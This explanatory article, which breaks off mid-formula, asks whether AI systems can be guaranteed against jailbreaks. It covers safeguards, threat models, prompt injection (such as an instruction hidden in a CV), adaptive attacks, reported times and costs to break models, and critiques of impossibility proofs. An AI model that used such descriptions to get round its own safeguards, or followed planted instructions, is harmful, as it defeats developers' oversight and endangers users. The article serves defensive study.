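# Can an AI system be guaranteed against jailbreaks when some users are malicious?

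## What a guarantee against jailbreaks would have to say

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes an artificial intelligence (AI) system produce something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Most of these systems are large language models, which are trained on very large collections of writing and generate text a fragment at a time, or products built around them, such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these systems to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a chemical weapon or an attack on a computer network, and add further checks in case the training fails. Some users deliberately try to get past these safeguards. Researchers have studied for several years whether a developer could ever guarantee that such attempts will fail. The question became a practical one in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's model Claude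 Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak.

### How a chat system handles a request

An application sends the model a user's message as part of a longer text, called the context. The context usually opens with a system prompt, which gives the developer's standing instructions about the task and its limits. The earlier turns of the conversation follow, then the new message and, in many products, material the system has fetched, such as web pages or files. The model processes all of this as one stream and generates a reply. Nothing in that format forces the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's. The model has to learn to do so in training, and it learns this imperfectly.

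Safeguards sit at several points along this path. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines them as technical interventions by developers to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. Refusal training is a safeguard that acts on the model itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes two common forms. In one, the model learns to imitate sample refusals. In the other, it learns from pairs of replies in which the harmless one is labelled as better. The paper also cites evidence that such training is fairly shallow, in that much of its effect comes from changing the first few words of a reply while the underlying knowledge stays in place.

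Filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models called classifiers, that inspect inputs or outputs and block some of them. An output can look harmless unless it is read alongside the question, so the system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* examines both together. To save computing power, it screens all traffic with a lightweight detector that works on the model's internal activity, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. When a filter flags an input or output, the system may end the conversation or, as with Fable 5, hand the request to a less capable model.

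Monitoring and account checks work more slowly. Monitoring looks for patterns of misuse across many conversations, often after the fact. Account checks determine who may use a capability at all, as banks verify their customers. A guarantee would have to specify which of these parts it covers, since a model that is easy to jailbreak on its own may be part of a system that is hard to jailbreak.

### Who attacks, and with what

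The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classes a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, meaning that the attacker is the system's main user. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a document or web page that the system later reads, and the user may be innocent. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a survey of attacks on language models, makes the same distinction between outside data and direct interaction. A job applicant might hide an instruction in a CV, and an employer's assistant might follow it. Vetting the employer's account would not prevent this. A guarantee against jailbreaks concerns the malicious user, who wants the forbidden output and will help the system produce it.

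Jailbreaks also vary widely in how much they unblock. A universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that unblocks a wide range of forbidden requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's attacks on leading models, Xander Davies compares it to a recipe and contrasts it with a single toxic output. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else. Promises about the two are easy to confuse. In its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic reported that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, but conceded that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower ones.

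A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, knowledge and resources they have. The powers NIST lists include sending queries, altering documents that the system will read, and altering the training data or the model itself. An attacker may know anything from everything about the system (a white-box attack) to almost nothing (a black-box attack). Someone who can modify the model can train it not to refuse, so any serious candidate for a guarantee excludes such attackers.

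The attacker's knowledge of the defence matters nearly as much. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes a defence that rewrites prompts before the model receives them, distinguishes an attacker who is unaware of the defence, one who knows that some such defence is running, and one who knows the exact rewriting rule and can tune an attack against it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. The paper tests the defence against the unaware attacker and claims no robustness against the adaptive one, so its results cannot support a guarantee for any system if attackers might learn how its defences work.

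### The central argument

The case against certainty does not depend on the details of any model. It runs as follows.

1. A chat system accepts far more inputs than anyone can test. If its vocabulary holds 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^500 different messages of only 100 fragments each.
2. Some of those inputs may defeat the safeguards.
3. A malicious user searches for exactly those inputs, and learns from failed attempts, from published techniques and from whatever is known about the defence.
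4. Testers can try only a minute share of the inputs, and their selection need not resemble the attacker's.
5. A record of passed tests, however long, therefore does not establish that no jailbreak exists.

The third step matters most. Engineers in many fields work with more possible inputs than they can test, and a rare fault will seldom occur if nobody is looking for it. Shah and colleagues argue that where there is no adversary, ordinary safety practice, including testing, can drastically reduce the risk.

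*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) shows that a defence can look near-perfect in tests and still fail against new attacks. The researchers trained three small models to avoid only one thing, the word "purple", including under attack. On ordinary test questions that invited the word, the trained models kept it out of at least 99% of replies. When the questions came with attack strings that the models had not seen in training, the figure was 100%. The researchers then searched for new attack strings against the finished models, and the share of safe replies fell to between 0 and 8.7%.

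The argument's conclusion, that we cannot be certain there is no jailbreak, is about our evidence. People often confuse it with the stronger claim that a jailbreak always exists. A particular system might have no jailbreak even if nobody can show it. The fifth step also doesn't rule out certainty by other means. Mathematicians prove facts about infinitely many numbers without checking each one, and a proof about a system's structure could in principle do the same for its inputs.

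Without further conditions, the stronger claim is false, and the purple experiment contains the counterexample. A filter that withholds every reply containing the word "purple" works against every input, whatever the attacker knows, because a simple program can check for the word exactly. Harmful content is harder to check for. Kim and colleagues distinguish the outputs that really are unsafe from the working definition that a defence enforces. If the definition misses some unsafe outputs, an attacker can aim for those, even when the defence enforces the definition perfectly. A guarantee therefore has to define "unsafe" precisely enough for someone to check.

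Developers differ on whether they describe full robustness as impossible today or impossible for any model. In June 2026, Anthropic said it suspected that perfect resistance is "not currently possible" for any provider, which is a claim about the state of the art. Later that month, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) went further and called it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust. Shah and colleagues wrote that it "might not be possible". None of these statements is a proof. Davies reported that the institute's team had jailbroken every model it had tried to test. This shows that those models can be jailbroken and gives reason to expect the same of their successors, but showing it for all possible systems would take a different kind of argument.

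### Average case and worst case

Some notation makes the competing promises easier to compare. Let X be the set of allowed inputs, with a whole conversation counting as one input. Let S(x) be what the complete system, safeguards included, returns for input x, and let U be the set of unsafe outputs. An average-case guarantee has this form:

Pr[S(x) ∈ U] ≤ ε, for x drawn at random from D

Here D stands for the mix of inputs in ordinary use and ε for a small number, say one in a million. In words, the probability that an ordinary request produces an unsafe output is at most ε. The worst-case guarantee drops the probability:

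S(x) ∉ U, for every x in X

No allowed input whatever produces an unsafe output. A single bad message among the 10^500 leaves the first promise intact and breaks the second.

Malicious users do not draw their messages from D, so we can infer little about them from the first promise. Kim and colleagues score defences by replacing D with the inputs that a particular attack generates. But a defence has to withstand all attacks, so its score against any one of them is only an upper limit on its real strength. Much larger tests have a similar limitation. Anthropic reported that 198,000 attempts to break its newer filters, over some 1,700 hours, exposed one high-risk vulnerability, or about 0.005 per thousand attempts. That rate is an average over what those testers happened to try, not the next attacker's chance of success. Someone who already knew of the vulnerability would have quite different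 odds.

Chance also matters because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse an input once and comply with the same input the next time. *DoubtProbe* (2026), another proposed defence, therefore treats an attack's success as a probability over the model's random choices. The worst-case guarantee then becomes that, for every input, the probability of an unsafe output is at most δ. But if each try succeeds independently with probability δ, the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − δ)^k, which is about 63% for δ = 0.001 and a thousand tries. A limit on the probability per message therefore gives little protection unless something also limits the number of messages.

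### The system that refuses everything

One system meets the worst-case condition with no difficulty. It returns the same refusal to every input, and since the refusal is harmless, S(x) never falls in U. Shah and colleagues call this the trivial solution to harmlessness. Kim and colleagues make the same point about a system that always outputs "I don't know", a move that returns in the debate over hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods. "No AI system can be guaranteed against jailbreaks" is therefore wrong as it stands. The claim worth examining is about useful systems, and it needs a second condition, for example:

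Pr[S(x) is helpful] ≥ 1 − η, for x drawn at random from B

B is the mix of legitimate requests, and η is the share of them that the developer can tolerate refusing. The open question is whether one system can satisfy both this condition and the worst-case one, with η small enough that people would still want to use it.

Developers already trade one condition against the other. The prototype in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) withstood thousands of hours of attempts at a universal jailbreak but refused too many harmless requests. A revised version raised refusals by only 0.38%, and the newer system described above refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real traffic. For Fable 5, the company instead accepted more refusals by widening what it calls a safety margin, the probably innocent cybersecurity requests that the filters block anyway. Anthropic says that a jailbreak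 that unlocks only these requests gives access to nothing very dangerous.

Better filters could narrow this trade-off, but they cannot remove it where the same words serve both a legitimate and a criminal purpose. If a security consultant and a criminal hacker send identical requests, a system that receives only the text has no basis for treating them differently, so it must either refuse the consultant or help the hacker. Anthropic acknowledges this problem for what it calls high-risk dual use, where the difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. For now, it intends Fable 5 to block such requests from everyone. Account checks can supply the missing facts, but the guarantee then depends on how hard it is to lie about one's identity.

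### Four kinds of guarantee

An absolute guarantee means the worst-case condition holds in full, so no allowed input produces an unsafe output, however clever or rich the attacker is. The filter for the word "purple" provides such a guarantee, but no one has anything comparable for "dangerous advice".

A probabilistic guarantee allows a small chance of failure and puts a bound on it. The meaning of that bound depends on what is random. If the input is random, the guarantee covers only the average case, and an attacker can get around it by choosing inputs that cause failures. If the randomness is in the model or the defence, and the bound holds for every input, the guarantee also gives some protection against an attacker, though the chance that at least one attack succeeds can grow with repeated tries.

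Computational guarantees come from cryptography. A lucky guess could reveal the key to an encrypted message, but users rely on the search taking too long for any attacker to complete. The equivalent guarantee for jailbreaks would be that no attacker limited to t steps of computation finds one with probability above δ. Jailbreaks could still exist under this guarantee, so a proof that they exist would not refute it. Guarantees of this sort normally rest on an unproved assumption that some problem is hard. They also protect only against people who have to search for a jailbreak, not against someone who receives a working one from a friend.

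The economic guarantee is the least demanding. It is that a successful attack takes more time or money than it is worth to the attacker, and it comes closest to what developers now aim for. Anthropic described its goal for Fable 5 as making jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, with monitoring to detect and shut down those that succeed. Evaluators have begun to measure the time and money that attacks take. Davies measured working time and found that one model was broken in about ten minutes, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. The research organisation FAR.AI measured money, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two of the four models it tested were broken for under $300 each.

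Both sides of that comparison change. A sum that deters a bored teenager will not deter an intelligence service, and a jailbreak costs almost nothing once somebody posts it online. The value of success also changes. In its draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a model jailbroken into finding Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before anyone else could find the flaw, but the same output from the same model would rate zero today because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell.

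## Impossibility proofs from logic and computability

Some researchers have tried to prove that no AI system can be absolutely guaranteed against jailbreaks. Unlike a record of broken models, such a proof would also cover systems that nobody has built yet. The researchers mostly use results in logic from the 1930s. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent set of axioms that a program could list proves every truth of arithmetic, and Alan Turing showed that no general method can answer certain questions about programs. These theorems are beyond dispute, but their application to jailbreaks is less certain, and two well-known arguments of this kind fail.

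### Rice's theorem

Turing asked whether a given program eventually stops. Suppose some program D answered this correctly for every program and every input. We could then write a program G that reads another program's code and uses D to predict whether that program stops when run on its own code. G runs forever if D predicts that the program stops, and stops if D predicts that the program runs forever. If we run G on its own code, D's prediction is wrong either way, so D cannot exist.

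In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to all non-trivial properties of what programs compute, meaning properties that some programs have and others lack. Under Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has such a property. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as its length, which are often easy to check.

The proof shows that any such decision procedure could be used to solve Turing's halting problem. One example is a procedure that can tell whether any given program ever prints forbidden text. For any program A, we can write a new program that runs A with its output hidden and then prints the forbidden text. The new program prints the text exactly when A stops, so the procedure could also tell whether A stops. Turing showed that no procedure can do that for every program.

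*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers above two for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe only if it finds one. The program is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved that conjecture. Test runs of up to a million steps find nothing wrong. Seeing the program open the safe would prove a violation, but no number of uneventful steps can prove that it never will.

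An AI model is a program, so the theorem applies to models as a class. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) assumes a perfect "judge", a program that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. The paper shows that even with such a judge, no verifier can determine for every possible AI model whether the judge would return "true" for all of its outputs. This is because a model could contain a copy of the verifier, run it on its own code and then do the opposite of what the verifier predicted.

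### One fixed model with a bounded input

Rice's theorem concerns a single procedure that has to be right about every program. A developer who wants to release a model needs an answer about that model, which the theorem does not rule out. Whether the model ever produces an unsafe output is a single yes-or-no question, and someone might prove the answer.

Limits on real systems can also make the question decidable. Melo and colleagues point out that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation and then stops. If its input is at most L bits long, there are on the order of 2^L possible inputs, and a program could in principle run the network on each one and apply the judge to the result. If the model chooses words at random, the program would also have to go through the random choices. The computation would be hopelessly long, as with the 10^500 messages. Systems that run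 in a loop, such as agents that keep acting until they judge a task finished, might never stop, but a cap on the number of steps restores decidability.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that being able to check one finite system is not enough. It gives no method that works for all finite systems, and a system that rewrites itself may turn into one that nobody has checked. Even for a fixed finite system, the check can in the worst case be too hard to carry out in practice. The objection is correct and matters for self-modifying AI, but a developer who freezes a model before release does not need a universal method, though each new version would need a new proof.

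Time limits do not guarantee fast checking either. Pérez-Acle proves that if a rule covers only a program's first T steps, a checker can always decide whether the program follows it, but any checker that is always correct must take nearly T steps on some programs. In simulations on 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that this obstruction was not typical and came from contrived, adversarial cases.

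Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves safely, which would be a serious problem if the attacker wrote the program. In a chat system, however, the developer writes the program and has every reason to make it easy to verify. The malicious user normally chooses only the input.

### Filters that judge outputs

The attacker has some influence over what the model writes, including any programs, and a filter has to judge the result. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, treat a policy as a set of forbidden strings. They call a filter *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output, *permissive* if it passes every permitted one, and *exact* if it does both. They prove that, for a model that can produce every finite string, an exact filter exists if and only if some program can decide, for any string, whether the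 policy forbids it.

If a model can produce every string, an exact filter for its outputs exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that a program can determine whether the policy allows any given string. If the policy is decidable, that program is the filter. Conversely, if an exact filter exists, a program can classify any string by searching for a prompt that makes the model produce it, then running the filter on that prompt and output. The search always succeeds because the model can produce every string, so the policy is decidable. If the policy is undecidable, every filter is wrong about infinitely many strings, because a programmer could correct finitely many errors with a list and obtain an exact filter.

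An algorithm can check whether any output contains a banned phrase, but by a version of Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it would perform a harmful action. Glukhov and colleagues had already applied Rice's theorem to the censorship of programs in 2023, in work that also covers disguised requests. The case is less clear for advice to people. Amer and colleagues prove undecidability for messages that lead a recipient to harmful acts, but only if the recipient can carry out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They say this is "not a theorem about persuasion". Nobody has shown that "dangerous advice about chemistry", once precisely defined, would be undecidable.

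If a model's replies have a maximum length, the forbidden ones form a finite set, so an exact filter exists, even if only as an enormous list. Amer and colleagues add that no single algorithm can produce the right filter for every length limit when the underlying policy is undecidable. Their result does not show that the filter for any particular limit is unavailable or requires a lot of computation.

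A system can be free of jailbreaks even if its policy is undecidable and there is no length limit. For example, a system that refuses every request never produces a forbidden output, as long as the policy permits the refusal. But when the policy is undecidable, a filter that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

### Vassilev's proof

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, argues that for any set of guardrails on any AI system that computes, some prompts will evade them. The paper, published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, adapts a version of Gödel's theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

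Chaitin's version resembles an old puzzle about the phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters". The phrase has only 57 letters, so it seems to define a number that can't be defined that briefly. Chaitin's theorem replaces definitions with programs. The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million repetitions of one letter have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a long random string can't be printed by a program much shorter than itself.

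Vassilev begins with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Γ is the set of prompts that the system owner's policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". A checker is a procedure C(T, p) that returns 1 if and only if the statement T is true and p is a proof of T that the checker can verify.

1. The set Γ is infinite. If it were finite, it would have a longest member. Adding a harmless sentence to that prompt would give a longer one that the policy also forbids, which is a contradiction.
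2. Fix a number n, and for each prompt x in Γ let T be the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n". There are only finitely many algorithms of length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, T is true for infinitely many x.
3. Write an algorithm that goes through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, in order of increasing length. When it finds a prompt x and a proof of T that the checker accepts, it outputs x and stops.
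4. This algorithm is short. Only the number n changes from one version to the next, and writing n down takes about log₂ n bits. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits, for example, and n is a million, the whole algorithm takes about 10,020 bits.
5. Suppose the algorithm did output some x. Then an algorithm much shorter than n would have output x, so T would be false for that x. But the checker accepts only true statements, so the algorithm can never output anything.
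6. T is nevertheless true for infinitely many x. For large n, these are truths that the checker can never verify.

Up to this point the reasoning is essentially Chaitin's, and it works if a program can handle both the checker and the blocked set. The search in the third step has to run through the blocked prompts, so the proof as written assumes that a program can recognise the prompts the policy forbids.

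Real systems can process only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window, so Vassilev gives a second version for finite sets of prompts. In one of its two cases, algorithms of length n or less output every blocked prompt, so T is false for all of them. The checker then never verifies T, and Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied. But satisfying the theorem would require a true statement that the checker cannot verify, and here T is false.

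In the other case, some blocked prompt makes T true, and the earlier argument repeats, but n is now limited. A program can output any prompt by containing a copy of it, so T cannot be true once n exceeds the length of the longest prompt by more than a small constant. At four characters per token and eight bits per character, a context window of a million tokens holds about 32 million bits. The search algorithm, including whatever it uses to recognise blocked prompts, must be shorter than roughly that. Vassilev treats the size of the algorithm's fixed part as out of scope, which doesn't matter when n can grow without limit but leaves a gap in the argument here.

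### Whether a prompt must get through

Vassilev concludes from the infinite version that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy", but this does not follow. The checker cannot verify a truth about how complex a prompt is, whereas a filter only has to determine whether to block the prompt. The proof also takes x from the set of prompts that the policy blocks, so by definition x does not get through.

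The proof cannot establish that some prompt gets through, because every step also applies to a system that refuses everything. That system's policy deems every prompt unacceptable, so Γ contains all prompts and is infinite. There are infinitely many prompts whose complexity its checker cannot establish, but the system refuses all of them.

The problem also arises for useful systems. If the ban on the word "purple" is applied to prompts, the blocked set is still infinite, and the proof still yields prompts whose complexity can't be proved. Yet a simple program can block every prompt that contains the word and pass all the others.

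One might read the paper more charitably, as distinguishing the prompts that a policy forbids from those that the checker stops. Vassilev's first example of a truth for the checker to verify is "x is an adversarial prompt that Π deems unacceptable", where Π is the policy. If the proof had shown that statement to be unprovable for some forbidden x, a system that blocks only what it can prove forbidden would have let x through. But the proof switches to the statement about complexity. In the purple example the two statements are unrelated, since pointing to the word proves that a prompt is forbidden, however complex it is.

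A valid argument for something like Vassilev's conclusion must also assume that the policy is undecidable and that the filter never blocks permitted outputs. Amer and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the filter passes infinitely many forbidden outputs if the model can produce every string. Vassilev criticises earlier impossibility results for their strong assumptions and presents relying on computation alone as an advantage. But without a further assumption about the policy or the filter, the purple example refutes the conclusion.

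### NIST's announcement and its advice

NIST announced the result on June 9, 2026, as a proof that a fixed set of guardrails is not universally robust against attackers who adapt. It said this implies that every AI system has some prompt that will make it break its rules, if someone can find it. In the announcement, Vassilev compared guardrails to mathematical axioms, in that one can add more to deal with each problem, but new problems will appear. The trade press repeated the strong reading. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) states that such a prompt always exists, however carefully designers choose the rules.

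The comparison with axioms is misleading in one respect, because Gödel's theorem limits which truths a set of axioms can prove, while a filter can block a prompt without proving anything. A finite set of rules can also correctly handle infinitely many prompts, as the single rule about "purple" does. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a criticism of the proof, so Vassilev appears not to have replied to objections like these.

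NIST advises organisations to keep red teams, which are people authorised to attack the system, constantly searching for new jailbreaks, and to update the guardrails whenever the red teams find one. It also advises planning to limit the damage and recover quickly "when, not if" an attack succeeds. Vassilev describes the goal as making a new exploit cost more to find than attackers can afford, which amounts to the economic guarantee. The proof contains no method for constructing a jailbreak, and Vassilev takes this to mean that defenders have room to improve.

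The advice is sensible even without the theorem, because testers keep finding jailbreaks in released models. The theorem matters more to someone deciding whether to fund work on provable safeguards. Part of that work would be pointless if every guardrail had to fail, but Vassilev's proof does not establish that.

### The jailbreak paradox

*Jailbreak Paradox* (Rao, Choudhury and Aditya, 2024), an earlier paper marked as work in progress, considers programs that detect jailbreaks. Its first theorem is that there will always be language models for which no strong jailbreak classifier exists, where "strong" means able to achieve arbitrarily good accuracy.

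The proof starts with a model G and a classifier that examines each input together with G's output. It combines them into a new model, G′, which gives a safe stock reply whenever the classifier detects a jailbreak and otherwise replies as G would. Rao and colleagues assume that G′ is at least as accurate as G and better aligned. Let G be the most powerful model that can be jailbroken, where power combines accuracy and alignment. If a strong classifier existed for G, G′ would be more powerful than G. Rao and colleagues call this a contradiction and conclude that no such classifier exists.

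The argument assumes that there is a most powerful jailbreakable model, but the paper gives no reason to think one exists. Many collections have no greatest member. For example, there is no largest number below 1, because 0.9 is followed by 0.99, 0.999 and so on. If every jailbreakable model could be made slightly more powerful and still be jailbreakable, none would be the most powerful, and the proof's starting assumption would be false.

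Suppose that a most powerful jailbreakable model, G, does exist. The contradiction still requires G′ to be jailbreakable, because G is the most powerful only among jailbreakable models. A perfect classifier would catch every jailbreak, so G′ would not be jailbreakable and could be more powerful than G without contradiction. The proof therefore fails for the "perfect jailbreak classifier" that the paper's abstract describes. The refuse-everything system shows that a filter can make a jailbreakable model impossible to jailbreak. A classifier that flags every exchange turns any G into that useless system, but a perfect classifier would stop the jailbreaks and keep the model useful.

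An imperfect classifier might leave G′ jailbreakable, which would avoid this objection. But it might also replace some good replies with refusals, which could make G′ less accurate than G. Even a sound proof would show only that *some* model lacks a strong classifier, and every released model could still have one.

The paper's second theorem is that a weaker model can never detect all the jailbreaks of a stronger one. The idea is plausible, since a model that cannot read Tamil will struggle to judge a conversation in Tamil. The researchers tried three jailbreaks, translated into Tamil, on three models and then had each model judge all nine outputs. GPT-4o, the strongest, judged seven correctly. A version of Llama 2 with extra training in Tamil judged two correctly, and the ordinary Llama 2 none. Nine outputs is a very small sample, and GPT-4o judged only one of its own three outputs correctly.

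The proof relies on the weaker model being worse at some task, but a model that is worse at a task may still be able to recognise a harmful result. For example, someone who can't write a working computer virus might recognise a file that contains one.

### What the valid theorems leave open

Rice's theorem rules out a universal certifier, meaning a program that takes any AI system and correctly reports whether it can be jailbroken. The theorem still allows proofs about particular systems, especially those that their designers have restricted to make a proof possible. Amer and colleagues cite operating-system kernels, the core programs that control a computer, as an example. Engineers have proved a particular kernel correct, although no procedure could do the same for every program. Later work also proves bounded guarantees for some neural networks.

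Melo and colleagues recommend building systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to certify an arbitrary model afterwards. In their simplest design, a judge program checks each of the model's outputs, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with a safe stock reply. If the model and the judge always finish running, the system's output satisfies the judge on every input, whatever the model does. The researchers concede that the main obstacle in practice is writing a judge that rejects everything harmful.

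A gatekeeper that examines programs can also be allowed some wrong verdicts. Pérez-Acle proposes a checkable list that contains every program the gatekeeper must admit and none that it must refuse. Safe programs that it need not admit may be on or off the list, so the gatekeeper can reject those whose safety is too hard to establish.

For AI agents that act on other systems, a monitor may prevent harm that inspecting the code would miss. No program can read arbitrary code and always predict whether it will delete a protected file, but a monitor that sees every action before it happens can stop the deletion. Amer and colleagues prove that this enforcement is exact, provided someone can list the harmful actions and the monitor can observe and stop each one. This approach does not work for a chat reply whose harm lies in what it tells the reader, because the monitor would have to judge the text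 before delivering it.

Amer and colleagues also show that, in principle, a text filter can be perfectly safe and nearly always helpful, even under an undecidable policy. The filter uses a finite list of outputs that covers, say, 99% of what the model produces in ordinary use. It passes the permitted outputs on the list and blocks everything else. No forbidden output gets through, and in ordinary use the filter blocks a permitted output less than 1% of the time. Such a filter is computable for any coverage below 100%. But chat systems seldom give the same long reply twice, so the list would be far too long to compile, and someone would have to classify every entry correctly.

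## Impossibility proofs from probability and geometry

Another group of proofs starts from assumptions about data and probability, and tries to show that an attacker can defeat any model that meets them. The earliest concern image recognition. In 2013 researchers showed that slight changes to a picture, often too small to notice, could make an accurate classifier mislabel it. Such a picture is called an adversarial example. Attackers quickly broke most of the proposed defences, and some theorists began to ask whether any defence could work.

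A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 numbers, which a classifier treats as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The classifier divides the space into regions, one for each label. An attack moves a correctly labelled point a short distance into another region, so the theorists asked how far a typical point lies from the nearest boundary.

### Concentration of measure

The answer depends on a fact about shapes. Suppose we add a margin of fixed width around a region of the plane. Among all regions of a given area, a disc gains the least. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) describes this as the earliest isoperimetric inequality, and mathematicians have since found many generalisations. On a sphere, a region that covers half the surface gains least if it is a half-sphere. If the sphere has radius 1 and lies in n dimensions,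 and A is any region covering at least half of it, then:

share of the sphere within distance ε of A ≥ 1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

On an ordinary globe, where n = 3, a margin of 0.1 raises a hemisphere's share of the surface from 50% to only 55%. With n = 1,001 and the same margin, the exponent is −5 and the share is at least 99.6%. This is because the squares of a point's 1,001 coordinates must add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically only about 0.03 in size. Almost every point therefore lies within 0.1 of the equator, whichever way the equator is drawn. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure.

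Much smaller regions also come close to most points. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a problem simple enough to analyse exactly in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*). A classifier has to identify which of two concentric spheres a point lies on, where the spheres are in 500 dimensions and have radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, a small neural network made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then searched the inner sphere and found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

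Gilmer and colleagues proved that a classifier's error rate limits the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error, whatever the model. If the classifier is right on a share p of the sphere, that distance is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to about 0.10. Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold, to one in a million, only doubles the limit to about 0.21.

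The theorem applies only to models that make some errors on the data. In the same study, a simpler network whose form suited the problem learned a perfect boundary from unlimited training data and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that another method gives a near-perfect robust classifier for the two spheres even with modest data.

Real images also differ from spheres. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images, yet the average distance from an image to the nearest error was about 6.6. For a trained network with an error rate of 0.7%, that distance was only 1.3. The network's error rate alone therefore did not require its errors to be so close, and the network could have become more robust without becoming more accurate.

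### Do real images fit the theorems?

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) removed the requirement that the classifier make errors. If the classifier assigns at most half the sphere to a class, the rest covers at least half, so by the inequality nearly every point on the sphere lies within ε of a point outside the class. Therefore only a tiny part of the sphere can be both in the class and safe from a step of length ε.

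The class might still be safe if its members cluster in that tiny part. Let V be the highest density that the class reaches anywhere, relative to an even spread over the sphere. The probability that a random member of the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε is then at least:

1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

With n = 1,001 and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 1 − 0.0042V. A class spread evenly over the sphere has V = 1, so at least 99.6% of its members are vulnerable or already misclassified. Once V passes about 237, the bound is negative and no longer shows that any members are vulnerable or misclassified. A class that occupies less than about 0.4% of the sphere can reach that density.

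Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar result for images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and it depends in the same way on how concentrated the class is. They list other ways to escape the bounds, such as letting the classifier answer "I don't know", although an attacker could then push ordinary images into that category. They call the question in their title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", ill-posed because the limits depend on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a change.

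People easily recognise slightly altered pictures, which suggests that robust classifiers are possible for natural images. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must sit almost entirely within a volume that shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Small volume is not sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same small region. If the classes are also well separated, a robust classifier does exist, though the proof provides no general method for finding it.

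In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested the geometric assumption on photographs of seeds and food and on AI-generated pictures. They estimated the volume occupied by each class as e^(−λn). For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 as the images grew from 32 to 96 pixels a side. These values are rough because the researchers had too few pictures and had to add altered copies. But at these values, Shafahi and colleagues' bound falls below zero for changes of the size that real attacks use, so the theorem doesn't explain why those attacks succeed.

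The attacks nevertheless became easier at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, many of them with defences, and measured the smallest change that fooled each one on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For one undefended network on the seed photographs, that change was ten times smaller at 400 pixels a side than at 64. The researchers leave open whether the data or the design of neural networks is the cause. Some evidence points to the design. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that a common type of image network has adversarial examples when its weights are random. The proof does not cover trained classifiers, because training changes the weights.

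### A language model as a mixture

The geometric theorems do not transfer directly to chat systems. They concern small changes to an input, whereas a jailbreak may look nothing like the plain request it replaces. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, used probability instead. They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text:

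P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

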